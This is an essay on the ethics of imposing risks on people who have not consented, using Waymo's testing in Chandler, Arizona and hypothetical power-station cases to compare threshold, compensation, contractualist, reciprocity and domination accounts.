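# Who may accept risks on behalf of people who have not consented to them

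## What does it mean to accept a risk for other people?

To accept a risk is to decide to go ahead with something even though a known danger remains. A mountaineer who sets out in doubtful weather accepts a risk for herself. Engineers, regulators, governments and companies more often accept risks that fall at least partly on others, such as people who live under a rocket's flight path, beside a chemical plant or near a store of nuclear waste. When companies build the most advanced AI, the risks may fall on everyone alive. Moral philosophy, and also law and safety engineering, deal with what could give anyone the right to make such decisions.

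A small dispute in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, contains much of the problem. Waymo, the self-driving car company of Google's parent Alphabet, began testing minivans there in 2017. Some residents slashed the vans' tyres or threw rocks at them, and one man aimed a handgun at a passing van and its driver. By January 2019 the police had counted at least 21 attacks, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019), though Waymo called incidents worth reporting to the police "extremely rare". One resident, Erik O'Polka, received a police warning after he reportedly tried several times to run the vans off the road in his Jeep, as Quartz's *I don’t want to be their real-world mistake* relates. He and his wife Elizabeth had turned against Waymo when a van nearly hit their 10-year-old son, who was playing in a cul-de-sac. "They didn't ask us if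 we wanted to be part of their beta test," she said in an interview that appears in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*. (A beta test is a trial of an unfinished product on real users.)

Her objection would stand even if the vans were quite safe, because it concerns who made the decision.

### Who creates the risk, who profits, who bears it and who decides

The van missed the boy, but Waymo had still imposed a risk on him. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. The person who would suffer the harm is the risk-bearer.

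In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) starts by identifying who is exposed to a policy's risks, who benefits from the policy and who decides on it. One person can hold several of these roles, and Hansson then looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. It helps to also identify who creates the risk, since they are often not the ones who decide on it.

In Chandler, Waymo created the risk. The company stood to profit, its passengers got rides, and road users in general might one day get safer streets. The people who bore the risk were the employees who sat in the vans, the passengers, and everyone else on the road. The employees and passengers had agreed to be there, but the O'Polkas' son had not. He was a third party, meaning someone who bears a risk but neither runs the activity nor agreed to take part in it. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom one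 of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed in nearby Tempe in March 2018, was also a third party.

Waymo's managers and the state government made the decision, and the state favored testing. Under an order Governor Doug Ducey signed in 2015, state agencies "must support" testing on public roads, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The order also set up a committee to oversee testing. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) describes the committee's job as working with companies on "the most supportive environment possible" while promoting public safety, and the department hoped that more companies would come. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that no rule required anyone to consult the residents. Even the city council has had little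 say since 2021, because state law bars counties and municipalities from adding their own requirements for autonomous vehicles, with an exception for airports, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813* summary.

Problems arise when the person who decides on a risk is not the one who bears it. People deciding about their own danger have every reason to weigh it properly. A company deciding about someone else's danger collects the gains while much of the possible injury falls on others, so it can underrate that injury even when it acts in good faith. It may also not know things that those people know, such as which streets the children play in. Liability law or better consultation could in principle fix both problems. Elizabeth O'Polka's complaint would remain, because even a perfectly fair and well-informed stranger would have made a choice about her son's safety without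 her. Philosophers disagree about why that should wrong anyone when no harm follows.

Still, some people will have to accept some risks on behalf of others. If every imposed risk needed the actual agreement of everyone exposed to it, any resident could forbid all the others to drive in her town, and the result would be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls "a society of stalemates". In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker defends a weaker demand, the "Participation Principle", which requires that the people affected by a risky decision take part in making it. Taking part would not give them a veto, but it is more than anyone offered the O'Polkas.

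Consent is permission that a person gives for her own exposure to a risk, knowing what she agrees to and free to refuse. Authorisation is permission from a person or body entitled to give it on behalf of those affected, and it can bind people who object. Waymo's passengers consented to the risk, whereas Arizona at most authorised the tests on the neighbours' behalf. Whether a public can consent to anything through its government is a separate and difficult question.

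The word "accept" is also ambiguous. It can mean putting up with a risk, as residents do, or going ahead with the activity that creates it, as a company does. Reports that describe a danger as "an acceptable risk" often leave out to whom it is acceptable and who decided that. From here on, "risk acceptance" means the decision to go ahead, made by someone with the formal or actual power to make it.

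### Worth taking, lawful, and theirs to take

People arguing about imposed risk tend to mix up three questions: whether the risk is worth taking given its likely benefits and harms, whether the law allows it, and whether the decision-maker had the right to take it. The third question is about legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others.

The Chandler tests are an easy case legally. The Arizona Department of Transportation announced in December 2016 that companies needed no special permits and that "nothing in state law prevents testing autonomous vehicles". A second order from the governor, in 2018, covered vehicles with nobody inside. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a company had to file a written statement that such a vehicle met the requirements, and the state could suspend or revoke permission if the company broke the law.

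At the time, a pedestrian had just died in the next suburb, and it was much less clear whether the risk was worth taking. The evidence now looks good for Waymo. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 92.1 million of them in Phoenix. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death over the whole distance than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, and about 90% fewer in Phoenix. These are the company's own calculations, and it concedes that no comparison between human and automated driving is perfect, but the difference is so large that most quibbles about method would not eliminate it.

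However, a good outcome does not settle whether the original decision was sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a very heavy load. Somebody decides not to reinforce it, the load crosses, and the bridge holds. Hardly anyone would conclude that the decision was right. People should be judged on what they could have known when they decided, and nobody in 2018 had data from hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

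Someone can make a sound decision that was not theirs to make. If a surgeon removes a dangerous growth from an unconscious patient during a different operation, when she could safely have waited and asked, she may have done what the patient would have chosen, but the patient still has grounds for complaint. Similarly, Waymo's *Seeing is believing*, a company survey, reports that nearly three in four Phoenix residents supported self-driving cars on local roads. This is good evidence that the cars are welcome, but not that anyone gave permission. People can also have the right to make an unwise decision. If the people of a town hold a fair and informed vote to keep using an unsafe bridge that only they cross, they may be making a mistake, but the decision seems to be theirs.

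There is a decent case that Arizona had the right to decide for Chandler. Voters had elected the governor, and when the legislature put much of his 2018 order into statute in 2021, the bill passed by 59 votes to 0 in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate. But the timeline in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* shows that for six years the permission rested largely on executive orders. The government that gave it was courting the industry, and a family with an objection had nowhere obvious to take it. The state's claim to allow testing in general looks reasonably strong, but its claim to have treated the neighbours as people with a say looks weak. Whatever authority Waymo had over the safety of strangers came from the state.

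In California, the legal answer changed while the technology stayed much the same. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure. Waymo replied that the incidents near the site had involved no injuries or collisions. Driving on those freeways became unlawful for Waymo overnight, but whether it is worth the risk remains open. The company's crash statistics do not help much, because they compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets only. Unlike Chandler's residents, Californians had a public body that used its power to check the company.

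### Ten thousand residents

The example so far has involved the danger from one van to one child. Many of the most important decisions involve rare accidents and large numbers of people, and in those cases the arithmetic affects who ought to decide.

"Risk" has several technical meanings. The most common one defines the risk of an accident as its probability multiplied by its severity, and dates from an American study of reactor safety in 1975. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk is the expected number of deaths. This number is useful, but it doesn't show how the risk is distributed among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 0.9 chance of death for one person with a 0.01 chance for each of a hundred people. Expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so minimising them would mean choosing the option that will probably kill one particular person. To catch cases like this,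 safety engineers also look at individual risk, the chance that one particular person is killed or hurt, usually per year. Individual risk doesn't measure how many people would die together, so they also look at societal risk, the chance of a single event that harms many people at once.

If a town of 10,000 residents sits beside an industrial site, and each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it, expected deaths are 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 a year. Two very different sites could produce this figure. One might leak small amounts of something toxic, causing deaths that occur singly and independently. The other might do no harm unless it explodes, which would kill everyone in the town.

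| | Scattered deaths | One event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly risk to each resident | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one death in a year | about 9.5% | 0.001% |
| Chance that all 10,000 die in a year | effectively zero | 0.001% |
| Chance of at least one death in 50 years | about 99% | 0.05% |

Neither a resident who cares only about her own survival nor an official who counts only expected deaths has a reason to prefer one site over the other. Many people would still worry more about the explosion, and philosophers dispute whether that extra aversion to disaster is reasonable. The case for different decision-makers rests on who can check the estimate and who is left to deal with the consequences, not on how that dispute is resolved.

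If a regulator can trace deaths to the leaking site, which is often difficult, she can use them to check the risk estimate. At 0.1 deaths a year she expects about three in thirty years, so if nine people die she has good reason to think the estimate is wrong and can tighten the rules. She has almost no such evidence for the explosive site. Even if the engineers were wrong by a factor of a hundred and the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 1,000 a year, the site would still have a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without one. Everyone is relying on a calculation that experience will almost certainly not correct in time, which is a reason to have people other than the operator, and probably other than a small town's officials, check it.

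The two sites also differ in who would bear the cost of compensation. If compensation for a death were, say, $10 million, expected compensation would be $1 million a year at either site. The operator of the leaking site could insure against that or pay it out of revenue. The operator of the explosive site would almost always pay nothing, but an explosion would leave it owing $100 billion, which few companies could pay. The cost would then fall on relatives elsewhere, neighbouring towns and the national treasury, giving those people a stake in the explosive site that they do not have in the leaking one.

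A local authority that answers to the residents and holds the operator to a limit on individual risk is therefore a plausible decider when the deaths would be scattered. If many people could die in a single event, there is a strong argument that a regional or national body should have to agree too. The wider body seems likely to outvote the town, since the nation gets the product while the town bears the danger, and this is a reason to require its permission in addition to the town's rather than instead of it.

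### When there is nobody outside

Human extinction is the most extreme case of the single event. If all eight billion or so people alive faced the same 1 in 100,000 yearly risk from it as the town's residents did from theirs, a rule based only on individual risk would treat the two cases alike. But expected deaths would be about 80,000 a year, and extinction would remove everything that made the town's case manageable.

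After an explosion in the town, outsiders can bury the dead, compensate the relatives, put the operator on trial and change the rules for other sites. Even then compensation has limits, since Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that money can leave the risk-bearers as much at the mercy of the risk-imposer as before. After extinction, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation or to punish the decider, so the decider can only be held to account beforehand. There is also no larger, unexposed public to give permission, as the nation could for the town. The deciders have a motive for care because they would die with everyone else, but they would still lack the agreement of people who might have judged the same odds differently.

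A risk of extinction is also impossible to escape. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat how hard it is to escape a risk as part of what puts one person in another's power, and escape is usually difficult but possible. A worker can give up a dangerous job. A family in Chandler could, at some expense, have moved to a town without test vans, though Erik O'Polka wanted Waymo to move instead: "There are other places they can test," he said. A risk of extinction is present everywhere, so a person who refuses it bears exactly as much of it as one who agrees.

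## When may you expose others to risk without asking?

People constantly expose one another to risks far smaller than extinction, almost always without asking. Making toast slightly raises the chance of a fire that kills the neighbour, a chance that Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, puts in the order of one in billions. If the neighbour had an absolute right against any risk, making toast would violate it, and so would driving to work or lighting a gas stove. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Such a right would not serve even the people who hold it, since they want to drive and cook too. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, therefore sets two rights against each other: a right that other people do not endanger us unless they have a good enough reason, and a limited right to do things that put others at risk. That seems correct,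 but it leaves open which reasons are good enough.

One obvious rule is to allow a risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total costs. Suppose a power station would save each of the million people in a valley $3,000 over its working life, but its smoke would kill about 100 of them. Nobody can tell beforehand who will die, so each resident faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed. If a death again counts as a loss of $10 million, the deaths cost $1 billion and the savings come to $3 billion, so under this rule the station should go ahead.

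If the wind carried all the smoke to the coast, where another million people live who get none of the savings, the totals would be the same, and so would the verdict. The verdict would also be the same if the smoke harmed only 100 people with a rare lung condition and the operator had a list of their names. Most people would have doubts about the first case and be appalled by the second. They want a rule that lets them drive to work but does not let an operator sacrifice those 100 people for the savings.

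### A line between small and large risks

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) rejects the view that people have a right against high risks but none against low ones. The view would explain why nobody needs permission to make toast and why nobody may play Russian roulette with someone else's life. According to McCarthy, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson also considered and rejected it.

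The power station exposes everyone who breathes its smoke to a risk of 1 in 10,000. It violates the rights of all these people if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and of none of them if it is 1 in 1,000. Either way, it makes no difference whether they live in the valley and share the savings or live on the coast and get nothing, which is one reason to be suspicious of such a threshold.

A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk over more people. McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million risk. If the threshold lies between those two risks, using the pond violates his neighbour's right, but using the river violates nobody's. Yet dumping the chemical in the pond will almost certainly kill no one, while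 pouring it into the river has about a 63% chance of killing at least one person, if the risks are independent. The operator of the power station could likewise spread the risk by building a taller chimney. If the smoke reached 100 million people and the harm stayed proportional to the dose, each person would face a 1 in a million risk. About 100 people would still die, but under the same threshold the operator would not have violated anyone's right.

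McCarthy gives up the threshold and accepts that every imposed risk, however slight, infringes a right. He avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose you will die without a drug, and someone who is away on holiday owns plenty of it. You may take what you need, although you will owe her for it. In Thomson's terms, you infringe her right but do not violate it, because enough good comes of what you do. For McCarthy, the amount of good required rises with the burden imposed. The pleasure of a Sunday drive justifies a one-in-a-million risk of death to a man who lives beside the road. It takes something like an emergency to justify speeding, and no ordinary benefit would justify exposing someone to intense radiation.

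McCarthy also argues that even when the benefit is large enough, the person imposing the risk ought to seek consent first, unless doing so would be unduly onerous. They need not obtain it. Seeking consent is often unduly onerous because the people at risk may be hard to identify or very numerous. This exception is sensible for a Sunday driver, but for a power station it awkwardly makes the duty to ask weakest where the operator endangers the most people. An operator with billions at stake can pay to ask a great many people, though, so perhaps what counts as unduly onerous should depend on the size of the project.

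Smith doubts that a right is worth much if a wish for toast can override it. He also offers a counterexample, a version of Russian roulette with very long odds. A man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. With six chambers to a revolver, the chance that he kills her is 1 in 600,000. The Sunday drive may be about as dangerous, yet a bystander may use force to stop the gunman but not the driver. McCarthy's explanation is that the gunman intends to put someone at risk, while the driver merely foresees the risk. In Smith's second version, the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays. He now has no wish to endanger anyone, but what he does is hardly any better.

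Smith keeps the threshold but changes what it measures. On his proposal, a risk is high if the harm would be normal, in the sense that it would need little special explanation. Roulette counts as a high risk however many revolvers there are, because the bullet had to be somewhere and the stranger's death would need no further explanation. A fatal toaster fire would need more, such as faulty wiring, something flammable nearby and nobody awake to raise the alarm. Spreading the smoke from the chimney does not avoid the threshold either, because if it would be normal for someone in a group to die, it must be normal for some particular member of the group to die.

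The same logic also causes trouble in the other direction. If every death on the roads needs its own explanation, such as a burst tyre or a driver who fell asleep, then a year with no road deaths counts as the normal outcome, although in any large country thousands of deaths are practically certain. Whether the power station's operator infringes anyone's rights would depend on how the station kills. If smoke particles damage people's lungs at random, as in Russian roulette, he infringes everyone's rights. If the 100 deaths come from a series of boiler accidents, each with its own unlikely chain of failures, he may infringe nobody's. That gives the mechanism a lot of weight when the number of dead is the same. Smith allows that one could also hold the ordinary probability threshold, which would cover some of these cases, but not boiler accidents whose risk is spread thinly over enough people.

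### Paying for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) asks why people may not do whatever they like to each other as long as they pay full compensation, which is enough to leave the victim no worse off. This idea looks attractive in the power station case. On the figures above, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $1,000. If the operator passed $1,000 of each valley resident's savings to someone on the coast, the payment would cover the coastal resident's expected loss, and the valley resident would still be $2,000 better off.

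Nozick's reply starts with how the two sides divide the gain. Suppose people on the coast would have sold their permission for anything above $1,000, and people in the valley would have paid up to $3,000 for it. If they had negotiated, the price could have been anywhere in between. When the operator pays full compensation without asking, the price is always $1,000 and the valley keeps the whole gain. Nozick thinks only an actual negotiation can accurately determine the price they would have agreed on, though one could try to estimate it.

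Nozick thinks society also has reason to prohibit acts that people fear even when they know they will be fully compensated, partly because nobody compensates all those who were afraid but never became victims. If you tell a man that you may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if you do, he will spend the month afraid, even if he agrees that $2,000 would cover it. He will probably sleep well if you tell him instead that you may take his car and will pay for every inconvenience. Nozick admits he is puzzled about why people feel this fear at all, if the act and the compensation together leave them no worse off. The fear might also fade in a society that grew used to such attacks, in which case it would not explain much about why they should be prohibited.

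The operator could pay everyone exposed to the risk or only those who are harmed. McCarthy regards both as full compensation, since a guarantee of payment in case of injury is worth as much beforehand as the cash equivalent of the risk. He prefers paying only the injured for practical reasons. With a 1 in 10,000 risk, paying everyone means making 10,000 times as many payments, and it requires estimating the probability of harm, which is often hard.

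Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, thinks convenience is not the only reason to compensate the people who are harmed rather than everyone exposed to the risk. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being seriously injured by falling aircraft parts. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm this way, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. The airlines could promise $500,000 to anyone in Jeb's position, or give all ten million people 50 cents each and nothing more. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million, but it would be callous to give Jeb 50 cents and tell him he has had his due.

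The power station is a worse case than Jeb's, because it kills people. Relatives may be owed payments, but no payment afterwards can restore the dead to where they were. Only payment beforehand can compensate the victims themselves, and that is the kind that looks callous. So compensation may well be a condition of imposing some risks, but it can do little to justify deadly ones. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* discusses the related case of harm that people could repair but not fully compensate, and argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of more such harm than anyone could realistically repair. Such a limit has a practical advantage, because an engineer who has underestimated the probability of an accident may still know how bad it would be.

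### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a different way to protect the people on the operator's list. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and their objections do not add up, so only the strongest individual objection matters. In Endörfer's example, it would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because Bob would lose his life and none of them would lose anything comparable. Each person on the list has the same kind of objection to neighbours who want to save $3,000.

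If nobody knows who will die, contractualists disagree about when to measure people's objections to a risk. Some judge the objections by each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view), while others judge them by what the eventual losers will have suffered (the *ex post* view).

If we judge the project before the outcome is known, someone on the coast can object only to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, worth $1,000 on the figures above. Someone in the valley would lose $3,000 if the operator gave up the project. The operator may therefore go ahead, whether the smoke stays in the valley or blows to the coast. Rahul Kumar defends this view but requires the operator to take due care and compensate anyone who is harmed. Endörfer explains that the view allows these conditions because people at risk could reasonably reject a principle that didn't require precautions or compensation when these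 cost little.

The prospects view never adds objections together, so the number of people at risk makes no difference. Suppose 100 million people live on the coast, each with the same 1 in 10,000 risk. The smoke will kill about 10,000 of them so that a million people can save $3,000 each. Even a crude total of costs and benefits would forbid this, because the deaths would count as a $100 billion loss against $3 billion in savings. But the strongest single objection on each side is the same as before, so the prospects view still permits it, unless someone on the coast can object on other grounds. Kumar does allow objections to the kind of conduct involved, for instance that it is unfair or discriminatory, but then those grounds would rule out the smoke, rather than the comparison of prospects.

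If we judge the station afterwards, about 100 people will have died, and a death outweighs anyone's $3,000. The station is therefore wrong both on the coast and in the valley, even though every valley resident might choose the gamble for herself. By the same reasoning, commercial aviation and much construction would have to stop. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists cannot avoid this kind of result. She says many of their principles amount to adding up harms and benefits under another name, while the rest work only for a few unusual cases and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct.

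The best-known argument for judging a risk by each person's prospects is Johann Frick's example of a mass vaccination, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018) describes and criticises the argument in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

| | What happens | Strongest objection beforehand | Strongest objection afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
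| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 are unharmed and 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

If we judge afterwards, by outcomes, Vaccine 1 is best and the other two are about equal. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Suppose only one child, Ann, needed treatment, and that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 would give her 8 and Vaccine 2 an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of each of the other children, so a doctor who gives them all Vaccine 2 can justify it to each child, including the thousand or so who die, as the best choice for that child. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, but he changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

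Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it. Suppose a clinic tests all the children, discovers that a vaccine cannot work for exactly 1,000 of them, and then loses the records before anyone sees the names. Those children are as certain to die as the thousand under Vaccine 3. But as far as anybody knows, each child again has a 0.1% chance of death, so the prospects view now permits what it forbade. Rüger also describes a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of weaker, ordinary glass. He will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25 and leave those hostages slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 from the single shot and 9.52 from the other option, so the prospects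 view favours killing whoever is in the weak box, though it is hard to believe that making the boxes opaque matters this much.

The power station raises the same difficulty in practice. If a medical test could identify the 100 people whom the smoke will kill, running it would turn a permissible project into a wrongful one, so the operator would have a good reason not to run it. Frick's partial answer is that the operator may go ahead without a very expensive test, because there are limits to what anyone must spend on information. This suggests that an operator could not plead ignorance if the test were cheap. Frick's defence still applies in full where no test exists.

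Endörfer argues that judging by outcomes is also less restrictive than its critics claim. It does not rule out every remote risk, because an objection counts at full strength only once it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. Full compensation can remove the objection if money can make good the injury. And if a ban would lead to more deaths than the activity does, the extra lives can break the tie. An ambulance may run a red light if obeying traffic rules would let two people die for every one that speeding ambulances hit. Similarly, the valley could have its power station if it replaced a dirtier one that was killing 200 people. Endörfer accepts most of the remaining restrictions, and suggests that perhaps nobody should route planes over people's homes without being able to compensate them. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) likewise defends the outcomes view as still worth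 considering, but concedes that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities.

Endörfer also uses Jeb's case against the prospects view. Before anything falls from the sky, 50 cents in cash and a one in a million chance of $500,000 are worth the same to someone neutral about risk, and a dollar in cash is worth more. Jeb therefore has no ground beforehand for insisting on the $500,000. Others could still owe him help simply because he is hurt. But if that duty extends to $500,000, the outcomes view would permit flying too, and so would be less strict than its reputation suggests. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, the prospects view is still callous.

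Neither view handles both versions of the power station well. In the valley, unlike on the coast, the people who breathe the smoke also get the savings. Judging by prospects seems right for the valley, where each resident faces a small risk in return for a larger benefit, but too lenient for the coast. Judging by outcomes gives a plausible answer for the coast but a strange one for the valley.

### A fair exchange of risks

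That difference is central to theories of reciprocity. Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be put at risk, meaning a right that other considerations can override. He must then explain what overrides it. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, his answer is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

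The legal scholar George Fletcher had made a similar idea the basis of accident law in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision neither owner owes the other anything unless someone was at fault. But an aircraft also endangers people on the ground, who do not endanger it, so if it falls on a house, the owner should pay even if everyone was careful. Fletcher asks who should pay for an accident and Hansson asks whether the risk is acceptable, but both consider what the person at risk gets in return.

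Under Hansson's criterion, the valley may have its power station, and the coast has a good complaint. The operator could answer that complaint by supplying the coast with cheap electricity. The coast would also have no good complaint if it had its own power station whose smoke blew into the valley. Driving and letting ambulances break the speed limit are acceptable for the same reason. Each of us runs a small risk of being hit by an ambulance, and each of us might need one.

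However, much depends on how broadly one defines the system. An operator could claim that the coast already benefits from the valley's factories, hospitals and taxes, and almost any risk could count as part of a fair exchange on that basis. If the benefit must instead come from the particular act that creates the danger, a woman who never drives could object to every car on her street, and the problem of paralysis returns. A reasonable middle course is to count only benefits that people would lose if the risky practice stopped. The deliveries, buses and ambulances that the woman gets from motor traffic would then count, but the valley's hospitals would not, because the coast would keep them even if the valley never built the station.

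An arrangement can also benefit residents on average while leaving some of them worse off. A resident with weak lungs might face a risk of 1 in 500 from the smoke, equivalent to a loss of $20,000 on the figures above, while saving only $3,000 like everyone else. The system does not work to her advantage, though it does for nearly everyone around her. Taken seriously, Hansson's criterion would require the operator to clean the smoke or otherwise make the arrangement worth her while. This makes the criterion much more demanding than it first appears, which seems to be a point in its favour.

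Of these approaches, reciprocity leads to the most sensible conclusions about the valley and the coast. But someone still has to judge what benefits a person, and that person may disagree. Jeb might prefer a quiet sky to any benefit aviation could bring him, and a valley resident might rather pay more for electricity than breathe smoke. Even if each of them gets a fair deal, it doesn't follow that someone else may accept it on their behalf.

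### When no harm follows

About 999,900 people in the valley will breathe the smoke and not die of it, and it is not obvious that the operator has done anything to them. Stephen Perry, as Steigleder recounts, denies that a risk is itself a harm. Suppose a quarter of the workers exposed to a toxin will get a serious lung disease. This may be because the toxin only affects people with a certain constitution, which a quarter of the workers have. Saying that every worker faces a 25% risk then means only that we don't know which workers have it, so the risk is not a further harm to those who stay healthy.

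Yet you can plainly wrong people by exposing them to a risk that does them no harm. A friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep wrongs you even if the chamber is empty and you never find out. Perry himself thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right without being a harm, because people have an interest in the security of the things their rights protect.

John Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing risk in terms of autonomy, meaning a person's ability to shape her own life by choosing among adequate options. Imposing a risk is like laying traps across someone's path. She may never step on one, but she has fewer safe ways to walk. Whoever laid the traps has also acted as though he had authority over her life. Like Oberdiek, Maria Paola Ferretti thinks a risk wrongs people by reducing their options, but she doesn't appeal to authority. In her view, respecting people as moral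 agents requires leaving them a certain measure of freedom.

Both accounts fit the sleeping victim reasonably well, since she has lost the option of sleeping safely. But making toast also takes a tiny amount of safety from the neighbors, so both accounts need a further test of how much is too much. Ferretti's version has the added difficulty of suggesting that one can compensate people with new options, so the operator could perhaps make up for the smoke by building a bridge and a college for the people on the coast. Maheshwari and Nyholm object to this for the same reason they object to money, which is that these people would still depend on the operator's decisions for their safety. They think Oberdiek comes closer, but that he describes people who wrongly presume authority over others, when the problem is often that they actually have power over them.

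Their example is Ms Carrion, a cleaner at Citigroup who worked during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic without knowing that she might have been exposed to the virus. She did not catch it, but afterwards she asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" They think she was objecting partly to what had happened and partly to the fact that her employers could do it again.

On one account, imposing a risk on people without asking can wrong them by dominating them, a term taken from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. The standard illustration is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and nobody would stop him. Such power can also change how people behave even when it is never used, because they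 may try to please whoever holds it or go to some expense to avoid them. On this account, an imposed risk can be wrong even when harm is very unlikely. The remedy is to give risk-bearers control, for example through a part in the decision, a way to contest it, and institutions that can hold the risk-imposer to account.

One can test the claim about small risks by comparing two imaginary power stations that differ only in the checks on their owners. Each gives its neighbours a 1 in 10 million chance of death. One owner can switch off the filters whenever he likes and owes nobody an explanation. The other needs a licence, must publish measurements, and must shut down if residents persuade an independent tribunal that the filters are inadequate. Nearly everyone would rather live beside the licensed station.

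Part of the reason is ordinary prudence. The unchecked owner might save money on filters next year, or might be wrong about the 1 in 10 million, and nobody could find out in time. This is a strong argument for checks, but it implies that the risk is not really so small. Maheshwari and Nyholm need the stronger claim that something is wrong even if the owner is honest, competent and certain to stay that way. The example of the kind master supports this claim, although slavery is so bad in other respects that it may not be a reliable test. People near a power station would still seem to have a complaint if there were no doubt about the owner's future conduct, but a fairly weak one. In practice there is always some doubt, so the case for checks does not depend on whether the stronger claim is true.

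The account may also imply that too many acts are wrong. People who throw a frisbee in a park expose strangers to a slight risk at their own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that such domination is a reason against an act, but not a decisive one, and that the benefits of frisbee or driving often outweigh it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that establishing a dominating relationship is likely to make imposing a risk impermissible, whatever the benefits. Their answer also weighs benefits against rights, which Smith disliked in McCarthy's view.

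A better answer is probably that frisbee players and drivers do not have unchecked power to begin with. They are liable if they carelessly hurt someone, and drivers also have to follow rules that other people can enforce and try to change. These checks do not require drivers to ask each pedestrian for permission. The harm a frisbee player could do is also quite limited, whereas the owner of a power station could seriously damage a whole region by neglecting it. This suggests that the need for checks depends on how much harm the risk-imposer could do, not only on how much he is likely to do. If so, Maheshwari and Nyholm are right that a low probability of harm does not make checks unnecessary, and their point matters most when the possible harm is very large.

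These checks do not reduce the harm from the smoke, however. If a licensed station kills 100 people on the coast, their chance to speak at a hearing does not justify their deaths for the sake of the valley's savings. Maheshwari and Nyholm mean to add to the other accounts, and suggest that a risk must meet both Hansson's condition and their own. They also concede that domination, as Pettit understands it, concerns relations between adults and does not obviously explain what is wrong with endangering a small child. The O'Polkas' complaint that nobody asked them therefore fits the account well, but the danger to their ten-year-old son may be wrong for a more basic reason, such as a failure of care.

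A tribunal or a vote would give the neighbours of a power station control over it only as a group. One resident could argue her case, lose, and still have to breathe the smoke. It is far from clear that she would have consented to breathing it.

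## Can a whole public consent to a risk?

A patient can consent to a risky operation because the surgeon can leave her alone if she refuses. The operator of a power station cannot exempt one neighbour who refuses, because either everyone nearby breathes the smoke or nobody does. Politicians and companies still talk about public consent as though a million people could consent in the way a single patient does.

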